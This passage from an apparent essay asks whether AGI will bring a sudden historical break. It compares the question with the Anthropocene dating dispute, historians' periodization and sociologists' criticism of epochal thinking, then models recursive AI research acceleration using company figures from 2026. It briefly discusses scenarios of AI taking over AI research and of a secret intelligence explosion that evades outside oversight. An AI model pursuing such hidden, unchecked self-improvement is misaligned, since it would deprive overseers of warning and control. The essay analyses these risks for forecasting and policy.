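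Neutral judges were hard to find. Zalasiewicz and one of his vice-chairs, Martin Head, belonged to the working group. Philip Gibbard, a voting member of the subcommission, and Stanley Finney, the union's secretary general, had both co-written a rival proposal. But the ruling has lasted, and Granados Mateo (2026), in *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures*, found that no attempt to reopen the question had gained much support. The official chart still ends with the Holocene.

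The union listed three concerns about the proposal: human effects on the planet go back long before 1950, they began at different times in different places, and an epoch shorter than a human lifetime fits awkwardly among units that span thousands or millions of years. At the time of the vote, the proposed epoch had lasted about 72 years, less than the 99-year margin of error in geologists' date for the start of the Holocene.

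### An event with no start date

Gibbard, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *A practical solution*, had suggested calling the Anthropocene a diachronous event, meaning a change that starts at different times in different places and so has no single start date. Geologists already use the word "event" for some of the largest changes in the planet's history, including the buildup of oxygen in the air between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. Events don't appear on the official timescale, and no committee has to approve when they began.

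Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues, in *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval*, compare asking when the Anthropocene began to asking when the English language began. One could make a good case for several beginnings, but English had no first day. They accept that human impact surged after the Second World War, in what researchers call the Great Acceleration, but regard this as the latest and most intense part of a longer process. For example, the number of giant dams has risen steeply since the 1930s, but people had already built hundreds of thousands of smaller ones by the early 1900s, permanently altering rivers and the land around them.

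Members of the working group thought the word "event" understated what had happened. Head and Zalasiewicz argued that an event is usually brief, particularly in recent geological time, and that the rival proposal looked more like a long "episode". Calling the Anthropocene an event would separate the term from the abrupt planetary change it was meant to describe. Zalasiewicz and colleagues complained that an event reaching back 50,000 years would include Mesolithic arrowheads and the Parthenon.

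Their better argument is the size of the mid-century change. Thomas and Zalasiewicz report that more than 87% of all fossil fuel use has happened since about 1950. They also cite an estimate that humanity used more energy in the next seven decades than in the previous 11,700 years combined. Plutonium, fly ash and plastics record the shift in sediments around the world, in some places to the nearest year. Zalasiewicz and colleagues add that geologists generally place the start of an epoch where they can recognise the change rather than where its causes began, so earlier causes don't count against a 1952 boundary.

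These figures are strong evidence that the change was abrupt and global, but weaker evidence that it had a start date. Edgeworth and colleagues accept the surge but not the date. The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what "Anthropocene" should name, much as Agüera y Arcas and Bach do over AGI. Which definition is better may depend on the task. Comparing sediments from before and after the surge requires a date, and 1952 seems a good one, but a researcher who wants to know why a river carries so little sediment has to count the dams built both before and after 1952.

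### What the divide hides

Bauer and Ellis object to any start date, including an early one. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Reject Proposal to Define the Anthropocene* reports that Ellis resigned from the working group because he thought it was defining the Anthropocene too narrowly. He and Bauer argue that an "Anthropocene divide" presents humanity as a single actor that began to change the planet at a single moment, which hides who changed what, where and when.

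Responsibility for emissions is uneven. Bauer and Ellis cite figures of 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year in the United States and 1.7 in India. Responsibility was also uneven long before industry. In early South India, not everyone had access to the irrigation needed to grow rice, and the farming that released methane also helped create differences in status. The Vijayanagara empire built large reservoirs there between about 1330 and 1565, and many still hold water, irrigate crops and emit methane. Starting the Anthropocene in 1952 would put much of the reservoirs' effect in a different epoch from the people who built them.

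Zalasiewicz and colleagues reply that this objection confuses the work of physical scientists, who measure how the planet responds, with that of social scientists and historians, who study the people responsible. This division of labour is reasonable, and someone who accepts the 1952 date can still ask who burned the coal. The objection is stronger when people treat whatever came before that date as natural.

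Conservationists who want to return a landscape to its natural state must also decide which past state counts as natural. In 1963 a committee led by the zoologist A. Starker Leopold recommended that the US government keep or bring each national park as close as possible to its condition when white people first visited. Under that baseline, everything Native Americans had done to the land counted as natural.

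A baseline from before people arrived would be very different. Lewis and Maslin report that North America lost 72% of its large-mammal genera between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and human hunters may have been partly responsible. If people had kept a meadow open with fire for centuries, a manager using the committee's baseline would have a reason to keep burning it, while one using the earlier baseline might let the trees return. The geologists' dispute did not create such baselines, which are older than the word "Anthropocene", and it is hard to point to a conservation decision that changed because of the 2024 vote.

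### Dating a change in advance

"Geologists don't deal with the future," Gibbard told the Earth science magazine Eos, "just the past." Renato de Almeida, a geologist at the University of São Paulo, told Eos that geologists named all the other epochs in retrospect, but nobody can yet know which planetary changes will follow a boundary in the 1950s. Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues answer in *The Anthropocene within the Geological Time Scale* that the planet has already moved beyond Holocene conditions and that the evidence is in the ground.

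People who plan around a future AGI can't give that answer. The plutonium had been in the mud for about seventy years when the subcommission voted, and the working group could say exactly where to look for it. People planning around AGI want a date before most of the evidence exists, and they haven't agreed on what would count as evidence. They also have no equivalent of the subcommission, whose decision geologists can use even if they dislike it.

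Much less depended on the geologists' date than on the date of the AI transition, however. Ellis told Zhong that the vote was "a narrow, technical matter for geologists, for the most part". After it, researchers kept studying human impact, and people kept using the word "Anthropocene". Dupuis uses an estimated date for the AI transition to decide which projects deserve money, so a mistake could lead funders to abandon good work. But planners don't need a marker that appears everywhere at once. A charity that trains farm inspectors in one country can watch for changes in that country's farms and government, and may be able to ignore whether AGI has arrived elsewhere.

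How sudden a transition looks depends on how long ago it happened, and this applies to both the Anthropocene and AGI. Lewis and Maslin note that changes which reach different places at different times look almost instantaneous millions of years later, because the delays are often smaller than the error in the dates. In recent layers, which researchers can date to the year, every change looks staggered to some extent. A historian ten thousand years from now might reasonably treat the arrival of advanced AI as a single moment even if it took forty years, but someone deciding in the middle of those years whether to fund a four-year project could not.

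## What historians and sociologists say against epochal thinking

Historians also divide time into periods, but no committee approves their boundaries and no golden spike marks them. Most still accept that they need periods. Some sociologists are more suspicious of dividing time this way, particularly when people do it to their own time. Both groups object to the first assumption behind binary time, that one boundary can stand for many different changes.

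Periodization is the division of history into named stretches of time. Woolf, in *Periodization*, quotes the historian W. A. Green, who compared it to classifying organisms in biology, except that biologists can touch what they classify. Green also thought that the periods historians settle on strongly influence the theories they later develop, often without their noticing. Woolf compares periodization to packing a suitcase, where some socks and sweaters poke out and other things have to stay behind, however soft-sided the suitcase is.

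### The long Middle Ages

French universities usually date the Middle Ages from 476, when the Western Roman Empire fell, to 1492, when Columbus reached the Americas. The French medievalist Jacques Le Goff disputed the second date in his last book. In its conclusion, *Periodization and Globalization*, he describes the Renaissance as "only the last subperiod of a long Middle Ages". He thought the next real change of period came with the Industrial and French Revolutions.

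In *Pieces of History*, a review of the book, Savy (2014) goes through the evidence. The division between the Middle Ages and the Renaissance began partly as a value judgment. In the fourteenth century, the poet Petrarch contrasted the darkness of his own time with the brightness of the ancient world, and later writers saw everything between antiquity and its rediscovery as an intermediate step. That put a thousand years of very different lives under one unflattering name, but medieval scholars prized reason and knew ancient literature well.

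Anyone who relies on the line can also miss what continued across it. The great witch hunt, which sounds medieval, ran from about 1560 to 1630, well after the Middle Ages had supposedly ended. The modern state was growing before 1492 and kept growing afterwards. In Le Goff's view, the rural economy changed too little between the sixteenth century and the mid-eighteenth to justify a new period. A historian who draws the line at 1492 is treating art, scholarship and exploration as the changes that count, while one who cares most about farming might draw it 250 years later.

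Savy finds this persuasive but objects that it overlooks how much had changed by the sixteenth century, when feudalism was in retreat, the Reformation had split Western Christianity, and trade and power were shifting from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic. Le Goff's criteria also leave the start of the period unclear. The old economy and the monarchies that the two revolutions swept away were older than the Middle Ages, so a period defined by them could stretch back into antiquity. Savy would rather treat the Renaissance as a cultural movement that passed through different places at different times. This is close to the diachronous event that some geologists preferred to an Anthropocene epoch.

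Le Goff thought historians needed periods to explain how continuity and change combine, but that a set of periods "can apply only to limited domains" of civilisation. Woolf agrees with the critic Fredric Jameson that nobody can avoid periodizing, and adds that people live in several periods at once. When he was writing, for example, a pandemic coincided with global warming and the resurgence of China and Russia. The historians' complaint is therefore fairly narrow. They object when people treat a boundary in one subject, such as painting or farming, as a boundary in everything else.

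### Epochalism in sociology

Historians know what came after the boundaries they draw, but sociologists who announce a new era are usually describing one that has barely started. Critics call this "epochalism", meaning arguing from the premise that the present breaks with everything before it. The British sociologist Mike Savage argued against it in *Against Epochalism* (2009), a study of how sociologists in Britain had thought about change.

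*The temporal ontology of modernity* (Carrigan, 2022) quotes Savage's later definition, in which epochalism "bundles historical periods together through the use of an overarching term" that people then use to give the period coherence. Carrigan applied the idea to Anthony Giddens, a leading theorist of "late modernity". A sociologist might group changes in work, religion and family life under that name. The shared name makes the changes seem related, though nobody has shown that they have a common cause or began at the same time. Someone could then explain rising divorce as typical of late modernity, even though rising divorce was one of the changes the term was meant to summarise.

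In a passage that Carrigan (2014) quotes, Savage also complains about sociology's constant agitation for new epochs. If every generation of theorists concludes that it lives at a turning point, most of them are probably wrong, or turning points are too common for living at one to be special.

*Postmodernism as pseudohistory* (Calhoun, 1991) offers a more useful way to assess a claim that a new epoch has begun. Many of Calhoun's colleagues thought that modernity was giving way to a postmodern age. Calhoun accepted that dramatic cultural changes were under way, then asked whether they departed from earlier trends and, if so, whether they were part of a transformation basic enough to show that modernity was dead or dying. He concluded that the changes were "real and major" but did "not yet amount to an epochal break", since many of them came from tensions that had run through the whole modern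 era. The word "yet" leaves room for later evidence to change his conclusion.

Savage's model for this kind of checking was the economist Thomas Piketty, who traced wealth and inheritance over centuries. In *Piketty's challenge for sociology* (2014), Savage credits Piketty's long view with rebutting epochal arguments about the speed of present-day change. Two hundred years of figures might show that a kind of inequality that seems new over thirty years is an old one coming back.

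### What reformers discarded

A misleading label may do little harm if only sociologists use it. Paul du Gay, who studies organisations, examined one that people in government acted on. He named the problem in *The Tyranny of the Epochal* (2003), an article on organisational reform, but by then he had been criticising the idea for a decade.

Du Gay (1994), in *Colossal Immodesties and Hopeful Monsters*, describes a story in which changes in the world around organisations make some ways of running them redundant and bring others into being. In this story, the hierarchical bureaucracy, which stands for the modern age, gives way to the entrepreneurial corporation, which stands for the postmodern one. A reformer who accepts this can dismiss any bureaucratic rule or rank as out of date without finding out what it does, and an official who defends it seems to be resisting the future.

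In Britain, Tony Blair's New Labour government set out to "modernise" the civil service. *Bureaucracy, citizenship, governmentality* describes how the government relied more on outside sources and political appointees for policy advice, and introduced performance management to make officials more responsive to political goals. Some of this was meant to repair fragmentation that had developed under the previous Conservative government.

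In *Office as a Vocation*, du Gay argues that the distinction between a public office and the person who holds it was among the main things lost in such reforms. He takes this point from the legal scholar Alain Supiot, who regarded the distinction as a prized achievement of Western law and politics. Because of it, an official who dislikes a benefit rule is still expected to apply it fairly, and a minister can't treat a department as personal staff.

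Reformers also dismissed some of bureaucracy's habits as "conservative". Byrkjeflot and du Gay (2012), in *Bureaucracy*, reply that this conservatism can help make government "responsible" and not merely "responsive". An official who insists on a legal check and a written record slows a minister down. A purely responsive civil service might drop both, but a court or the next government may need them. In *New Spirits of Public Management*, du Gay notes that people routinely call such practices "anachronistic", a judgment about their age that leaves open whether they work.

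Opinion can change quickly when people need something that reformers have dismissed as outdated. Du Gay recalls in *The Bureaucratic Vocation* that bureaucracy was seen as a nuisance to government, but within days of Donald Trump's inauguration as president it was seen as almost its saving grace.

Du Gay is more convincing about the purpose of these practices than about how much of them reform destroyed. Global Government Forum's *Rewiring Whitehall*, a history of civil service reform, finds that the traditional culture was resilient and that reform added new layers without replacing old assumptions. Some reformers also had reasonable complaints that did not depend on believing in a new age. In the 1960s the Fulton Report found that capable generalists dominated the British civil service, which lacked specialists and trained managers.

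It is also hard to show that the epochal story caused the reforms. Ministers who wanted cheaper or more obedient departments might have made much the same changes without it. Grey (2014), in *The Times (they aren't a-changing)*, argues that managers use the rhetoric of unprecedented change to justify reorganisations, and calls that rhetoric bogus. If he is right, people may sometimes decide to reorganise first and tell the epochal story afterwards.

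Du Gay himself relies on a claim of nearly unprecedented change. He quotes the scholar Gerald Caiden, who thought that public administration had rarely gone through such fast or radical upheavals, and Michael Lind, who compared the audacity of the reforms to that of Soviet collectivism. This need not contradict du Gay's criticism of epochal thinking, because reformers could have caused a real break in the institutions they ran even if they were wrong to believe that the world had entered a new era.

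### Predictions of AGI and who gains from them

Fisher and Severini apply this kind of criticism to AI. They call people who expect AGI to remake society "transformationalists" and distinguish a strong version of the view, in which the change is inevitable, from a weak one, in which it is likely. They think the dispute with sceptics depends less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, such as how far ahead anyone can predict technology and whether progress will keep accelerating. An expert on today's models has no special authority on those questions.

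In 1983, a decade before his better-known essay, Vernor Vinge made the strong version of the argument, that people could be surer of the singularity than of the technical process that would produce it. Ray Kurzweil tried to supply a law under which each technology improves rapidly and then levels off, but the next one climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traced this pattern from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through organic life, brains and human technology to a Singularity in the mid-2040s. This puts very different things on one curve, and it is unclear why the history of life should be much help in predicting the future of microchips.

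The philosopher Nick Bostrom held the weaker version, which depends on current trends in technology continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both likely but neither certain. The historical criticism is much less effective against this version, which is all that most planners need. A funder who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at one in three still has a reason to prepare.

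Fisher and Severini discuss dated predictions by Henry Adams, Vinge and Kurzweil. Adams's has failed, since 2025 passed without progress becoming a straight line to infinity. Vinge's window runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's date is two decades away. One failure is a reason to distrust precise dates, but it is little evidence of whether a transformation will come.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argued that the belief that AGI is close keeps money flowing to the few companies that can afford to build very large models, and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects AI already has. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a large enough future benefit can seem to justify any present harm. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's harm to the climate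 on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate a solution to climate change anyway.

The institute also describes a feeling in American politics that government will have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI, which sounds a lot like the story du Gay found in the 1990s. The institute thinks the people who lose influence are those who know the work, such as nurses who could judge how AI should fit into patient care.

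All this could be true even if AGI were two years away. A drug company profits when doctors believe its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. The profit is a reason to discount the company's word, but a trial that outsiders can repeat is good evidence whoever benefits. People on every side of the AI debate accuse their opponents of self-interest, so if a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both the warnings and the promises. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some chief executives warn about AI because regulation would protect them from start-ups.

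The institute needs separate evidence to show that imminent AGI is a false prospect, and the evidence it offered now looks much weaker. It cited a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also argued that large models can't create, only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. But the survey came out about eighteen months before GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to describe as a remix. The institute's account of who benefits is still about as convincing as it was in 2025.

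Belief can also affect what happens. In 1993 Vinge gave competition as one of his reasons for expecting the singularity. He argued that people had so much to gain that they would do whatever it took to get there first. Fisher and Severini think that confidence in AGI's arrival creates this competitive pressure. A prediction could then help to bring about what it predicted, even if it was poorly supported when it was made.

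### When continuity misleads

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, thinks that the habit of finding continuity can be just as misleading. Simon (2021), in *Domesticating the future through history*, compares the modern idea of history to a stock character in disaster films, the Obstructive Bureaucrat, whose only job is to get in the way of whatever the heroes need to do. (Du Gay would presumably want to hear the bureaucrat's side.)

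Simon describes how people "domesticate" something new, or make it familiar by fitting it into a longer story. They first redescribe it so broadly that it no longer looks new, then connect it to the past with a word such as "always" or "precedent", and finally present old and new as stages of one continuous development. He quotes a writer who declared that human enhancement "is nothing new" because people have used caffeine and tobacco for thousands of years to change their moods and sharpen their minds. He sees a similar pattern in the work of the historian Adrienne Mayor, who connects today's AI to Greek myths about beings that were "made, not born". Mayor warns readers not to infer that the myths directly influenced modern machines, but Simon thinks her broad category still suggests a deep continuity.

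This is a serious objection because a loose enough description can supply a precedent for almost anything, so finding one is not evidence that a change is ordinary. In 1945 someone could have described the atomic bomb as a larger bomb and pointed out that armies had always destroyed cities. Both statements would have been true, but a government that relied on them would have badly misjudged the next forty years.

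Simon also points out that comparisons over time need a subject that persists through the change. A historian can compare the French state in 1400 and 1700 because it is, in some sense, the same state. Comparisons between AI and earlier inventions usually take humanity as the subject and assume that people still make the decisions and use the tools. Superintelligent machines might end that arrangement. If they did, lessons from the steam engine would come from a different kind of history. Simon uses "unprecedented change" for such abrupt transformations, which people can't understand as the next stage of a process already under way.

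He accepts that long histories are often useful, including for adapting to climate change, but thinks they obstruct action when the future looks catastrophic and people are trying to avoid the worst outcomes rather than make gradual improvements. He also says that he is not trying to prove that the Anthropocene is new. That leaves a gap in the argument, because a familiar description can be accurate. For example, someone who calls AI a general-purpose technology like electricity may be domesticating it but may also be right.

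Kurzweil expects the Singularity to bring extremely radical change, yet he presents it as the latest stage of a process that began with the universe. By Simon's criteria, he domesticates the Singularity as thoroughly as any sceptic does. People who see history as continuous therefore don't always expect less change.

Simon and the critics of epochalism agree on more than their language suggests. Calhoun accepted that large changes were happening, and Simon, like the critics, doesn't want a single dividing line. Simon's term "plurihistoricity" means that several kinds of historical change go on at once, which is not far from Le Goff's "limited domains". They differ over what to assume before there is enough evidence to decide. Le Goff and du Gay expect anyone who announces a break to show what has ended, while under Simon's argument anyone who cites a precedent has to show that it still applies.

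Each side also suspects the other of making it easier to do nothing. In *Just Out of Our Reach*, a review of two books about the future, Andersson (2024) argues that vague talk of an "open" future separates the long term from the years in which people can plan and act. She thinks societies often know a good deal about what is coming but lack the will to respond. Simon thinks people fail to respond because they have made the danger look familiar.

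People can make both mistakes about AI. The AI Now Institute worries that belief in AGI could make public funding for science look unnecessary, because machines would supposedly soon make the discoveries. A government that cut its research budget for that reason would give up useful research because of a break that hasn't happened. A government that ignored superintelligence because the Greeks had already imagined artificial beings would be no better justified. Which mistake is more dangerous depends largely on how abruptly AI changes things, which people can partly measure.

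## Whether AI brings a sudden break

The best reason to expect an abrupt change is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which might fit decades of progress into a year or two. Work, war, science and law could then all change at nearly the same time, as the first assumption behind binary time requires. Without something like this, there is little reason to expect changes in such different fields to arrive together.

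### The feedback loop

I. J. Good's argument also works for a narrower machine than the one he imagined, as long as it can do AI research. Suppose AI matched an AI company's researchers at thinking of better ways to train models, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The company could run thousands of copies, and any improvement they found would produce AI that did better research or needed less computing power to run. Either way, the company would get more research out of the same chips, so the next improvement should come sooner.

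This workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI with everything it has learned, stop and restart copies as needed, and pass on what one copy learns to the rest. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train. The loop also runs mostly on software, so at first it would not have to wait for new factories. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the AI evaluation group METR, notes that in some economic models automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

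### When growth speeds up

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a feedback loop can still slow down. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of its ability also doubles the amount of research it does per month. The first doubling takes a year, and each one after that requires more work than the last. Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on how much more work each one requires.

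| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Faster and faster |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slower and slower |

In the top row, the endless series would fit inside four years. Growth accelerates only if each gain in ability speeds up research more than the rising difficulty slows it down. If *A* is the level of ability, its growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how strongly ability raises the speed of research and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

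Small changes in these numbers can reverse the result. Twice as many researchers rarely get twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. If doubling AI's ability made research only 1.4 times as fast, the top row would become 12, 12.9, 13.8 and 14.8 months, and progress would slow instead of exploding. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between accelerating and decelerating forces, and warn that the difference between them is hard to measure early on. That difference may also change as research goes on.

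Experiments could also hold the process back. If training runs that nobody can shorten take up 30% of a project's time, infinitely fast researchers would finish it only 3.3 times as quickly. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb by thinking twice as fast. AI might get around some of these limits by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. It would have more trouble with data that only people can supply, or with abilities it can learn only by acting in the physical world.

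The curve will presumably level off at some limit, but nobody knows where. If it levelled off only after AI had become a million times more efficient, the change would still feel like an explosion to the people living through it.

### Jumps in past technologies

The feedback argument describes something that has never happened, but we can look at how often technology has jumped before. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a study of nearly forty trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers collected successive records, extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. They counted a jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity, and a jump of more than a hundred years as a large one.

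The researchers found ten events that clearly caused large discontinuities and another five that clearly caused jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events departed from the trend by ten years or more, but the earlier data were too sparse or irregular for the researchers to be confident that anything remarkable had happened. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. This probably overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that people thought might contain one.

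The atomic bomb was among the ten. Measured by energy per kilogram of explosive, it represented roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

A jump in performance can also come well before any practical effect. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was on the list because it cut the time to send a short message from days to minutes or hours. The cable failed within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866. The steamship *Great Eastern* was also on the list, for its enormous size, but it failed commercially as a passenger liner, and hardly anyone considers it a turning point in history.

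The study makes a large jump in AI seem unlikely in any given year but not absurd. AI's progress so far is also some evidence against a jump. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, and less through rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But an intelligence explosion could happen without such a breakthrough, through many small changes that came faster and faster, even if no single change departed from the trend.

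### The industrial revolution, up close and from far away

The industrial revolution, to which people often compare AI, looks less like a sudden break than it did in the 1960s. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated then that Britain's output grew by about 2.1% a year between 1780 and 1801, and by about 3.1% a year over the next thirty years. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Nick Crafts and Knick Harley reduced these figures to less than 1.5% and about 2%. Much of that growth only kept up with a rising population. They estimated that output per person grew by about half a percent a year in the early nineteenth century, compared with the 1.6% or so implied by the older figures. At the lower rate, income takes about 140 years to double instead of about 44.

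The revision was largely about how much weight to give the fastest-growing industries. Cotton output grew by more than 10% a year in the 1780s, but cotton began as a tiny part of the economy. If an industry that makes up 3% of output grows by 12% a year while everything else grows by 0.7%, the whole economy grows by only about 1%. A cotton spinner and a farm labourer could therefore have disagreed about whether those decades brought a revolution.

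Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992 that national averages were the wrong measure because they could hide deep changes in particular regions, in how people organised work, and in the jobs women and children did. Both sides can be right, since the national total can rise slowly while Lancashire goes through a sudden upheaval.

Sudden breaks do appear over longer periods of economic history. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that a few exponential growth modes described them well. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. Each transition was short compared with the era before it. If another transition sped up growth by a similar factor, between 60 and 280, the world economy would double every three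 weeks to three months.

That is a lot to conclude from two earlier transitions, particularly as nobody recorded the output of Stone Age hunters and economists have to infer it mainly from rough population estimates. Smoother curves also fit the data. In one version of Hanson's model, industry complemented farming instead of replacing it, which made the industrial revolution a smoother transition than the one before. The economist Michael Kremer had argued in 1993 that for most of the past million years the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in step with its size, which gives a single, steadily steepening curve with no separate modes. That pattern no longer holds, because population growth peaked in the 1960s and has slowed since.

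So change over the same two centuries can look gradual in national income, abrupt in the cotton industry, and, across all of human history, like one of two major shifts in growth. A planner needs a scale that suits the decision. Hanson's is useful for asking whether growth could ever become a hundred times faster, but a four-year project needs a scale closer to Crafts and Harley's, or figures for a single industry.

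### Ability and its effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone because there is a gap between what a technology can do and what it changes. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had undeniably worked when the Manhattan Project finished and which quickly affected the war and the world order. They expect AGI to have neither a clear finish nor such rapid effects. In their view, no level of ability has special significance, and AI's economic effects depend on diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt it.

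Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. People had to develop useful products, workers had to learn to use them, firms had to reorganise, and governments had to write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, because its spread also depends on how quickly people adapt. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, and they think society shouldn't. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on, and that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, by its effects.

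One reply is that AI may spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to rebuild the factory, but AI reaches users through computers and networks they already have. AI could also help firms adopt it, such as by rewriting their old software or training their staff. This probably shortens the delay without removing it. Writing software faster doesn't make a regulator approve a drug sooner, and a hospital may have good reasons to move slowly.

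Slow diffusion is also less likely to prevent a sudden break if a few users are enough to cause one. One army with much better weapons or one gang with much better hacking tools could do great damage before most firms had adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that ability is not the same as power, and that people can decide how much access to give AI. That is true of a company that wants to be careful, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who doesn't.

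Slow adoption might not prevent an intelligence explosion, because one could take place inside a few companies. An AI developer can use its models in its own research before hospitals or law firms adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, because of the cost of computing, the need for real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they allow that they could be wrong, in which case some effects might be abrupt even if wider adoption was slow, and they want systems that would give early warning of such a speed-up. They add that the usual definitions of AGI wouldn't help with this, since AI could meet one without being able to improve itself, or improve itself without meeting one.

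This leaves them closer to their opponents than the titles of their essays suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they placed well beyond the systems of the time. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Both expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and thought models might score perfectly on most existing tests and still fail at mundane tasks. They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, but disagreed about how likely strong AGI was to come soon. Both groups therefore accepted that a break was possible, but only if AI became far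 more capable than the median person.

### Smooth progress that looks like a cliff

Google DeepMind's safety researchers took a position between these two in April 2025. They assumed that AI would not make large, sudden jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing and research effort grew smoothly. If so, developers could find safety problems in slightly weaker systems before building stronger ones.

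The DeepMind researchers assumed that AI would improve steadily relative to inputs such as research work, but they did not assume that it would improve steadily over time. Suppose a company's models gain one point on some scale for every thousand researcher-years of work. With a thousand researchers, they gain one point a year. If AI then does the work of fifty thousand researchers, they gain fifty points a year. Plotted against work, the points form a straight line, but plotted against dates, they suddenly start to climb much faster. The researchers accepted that AI might speed up research in this way. An engineer who tests a model after every fixed amount of research could therefore see steady progress, while a parliament that meets for the same number of weeks each year could see a sudden break.

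The report by Genewein and colleagues, published in June 2026, has a similar gap. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines the number and quality of chips with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. For every AI that can run today, it would then be possible to run more copies than there are people on Earth. But they don't know how much this growth would improve AI's abilities. If each step in ability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, AI would improve by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, it would also grow tenfold a year. The same growth in computing power would look like a sudden break only in the second case.

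Genewein and colleagues expect further changes after AGI and give a reason to expect some before it. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first system to match the median person on most tasks will be far ahead of people on some of them. AGI is therefore a poor choice for a single boundary, even if the changes before and after it are very large and fast.

### Measurements from inside the companies

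By late 2026, AI was already doing a good deal of AI research, and three leading companies had released some evidence of how much it helped, so people could base their arguments about the feedback loop partly on evidence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

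Doubling a success rate in seven months is fast, but it doesn't mean AI did half of OpenAI's research. If a project had five such tasks and the agents had an independent 46% chance at each, they would finish the whole project unaided about 2% of the time. At 79%, they would finish it about 31% of the time. A moderate improvement on each task can therefore suddenly increase how many whole projects AI can do alone. People can also correct failures along the way, and OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI development.

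Google had reached a different conclusion a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. Google's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and Google credited the model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives more of the report's figures. Code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% of the total in April to 91% in September, which would look like a sudden break if taken alone, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

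In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report but may not contradict it, because he was describing AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. Such help could make a team much faster at some stages without yet speeding up the whole process. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. For now the report is better evidence because it was designed to measure the effect, although a company might well understate acceleration in a safety report and overstate it when talking about its products.

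The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They compared the pace of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025 with the pace since.

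| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

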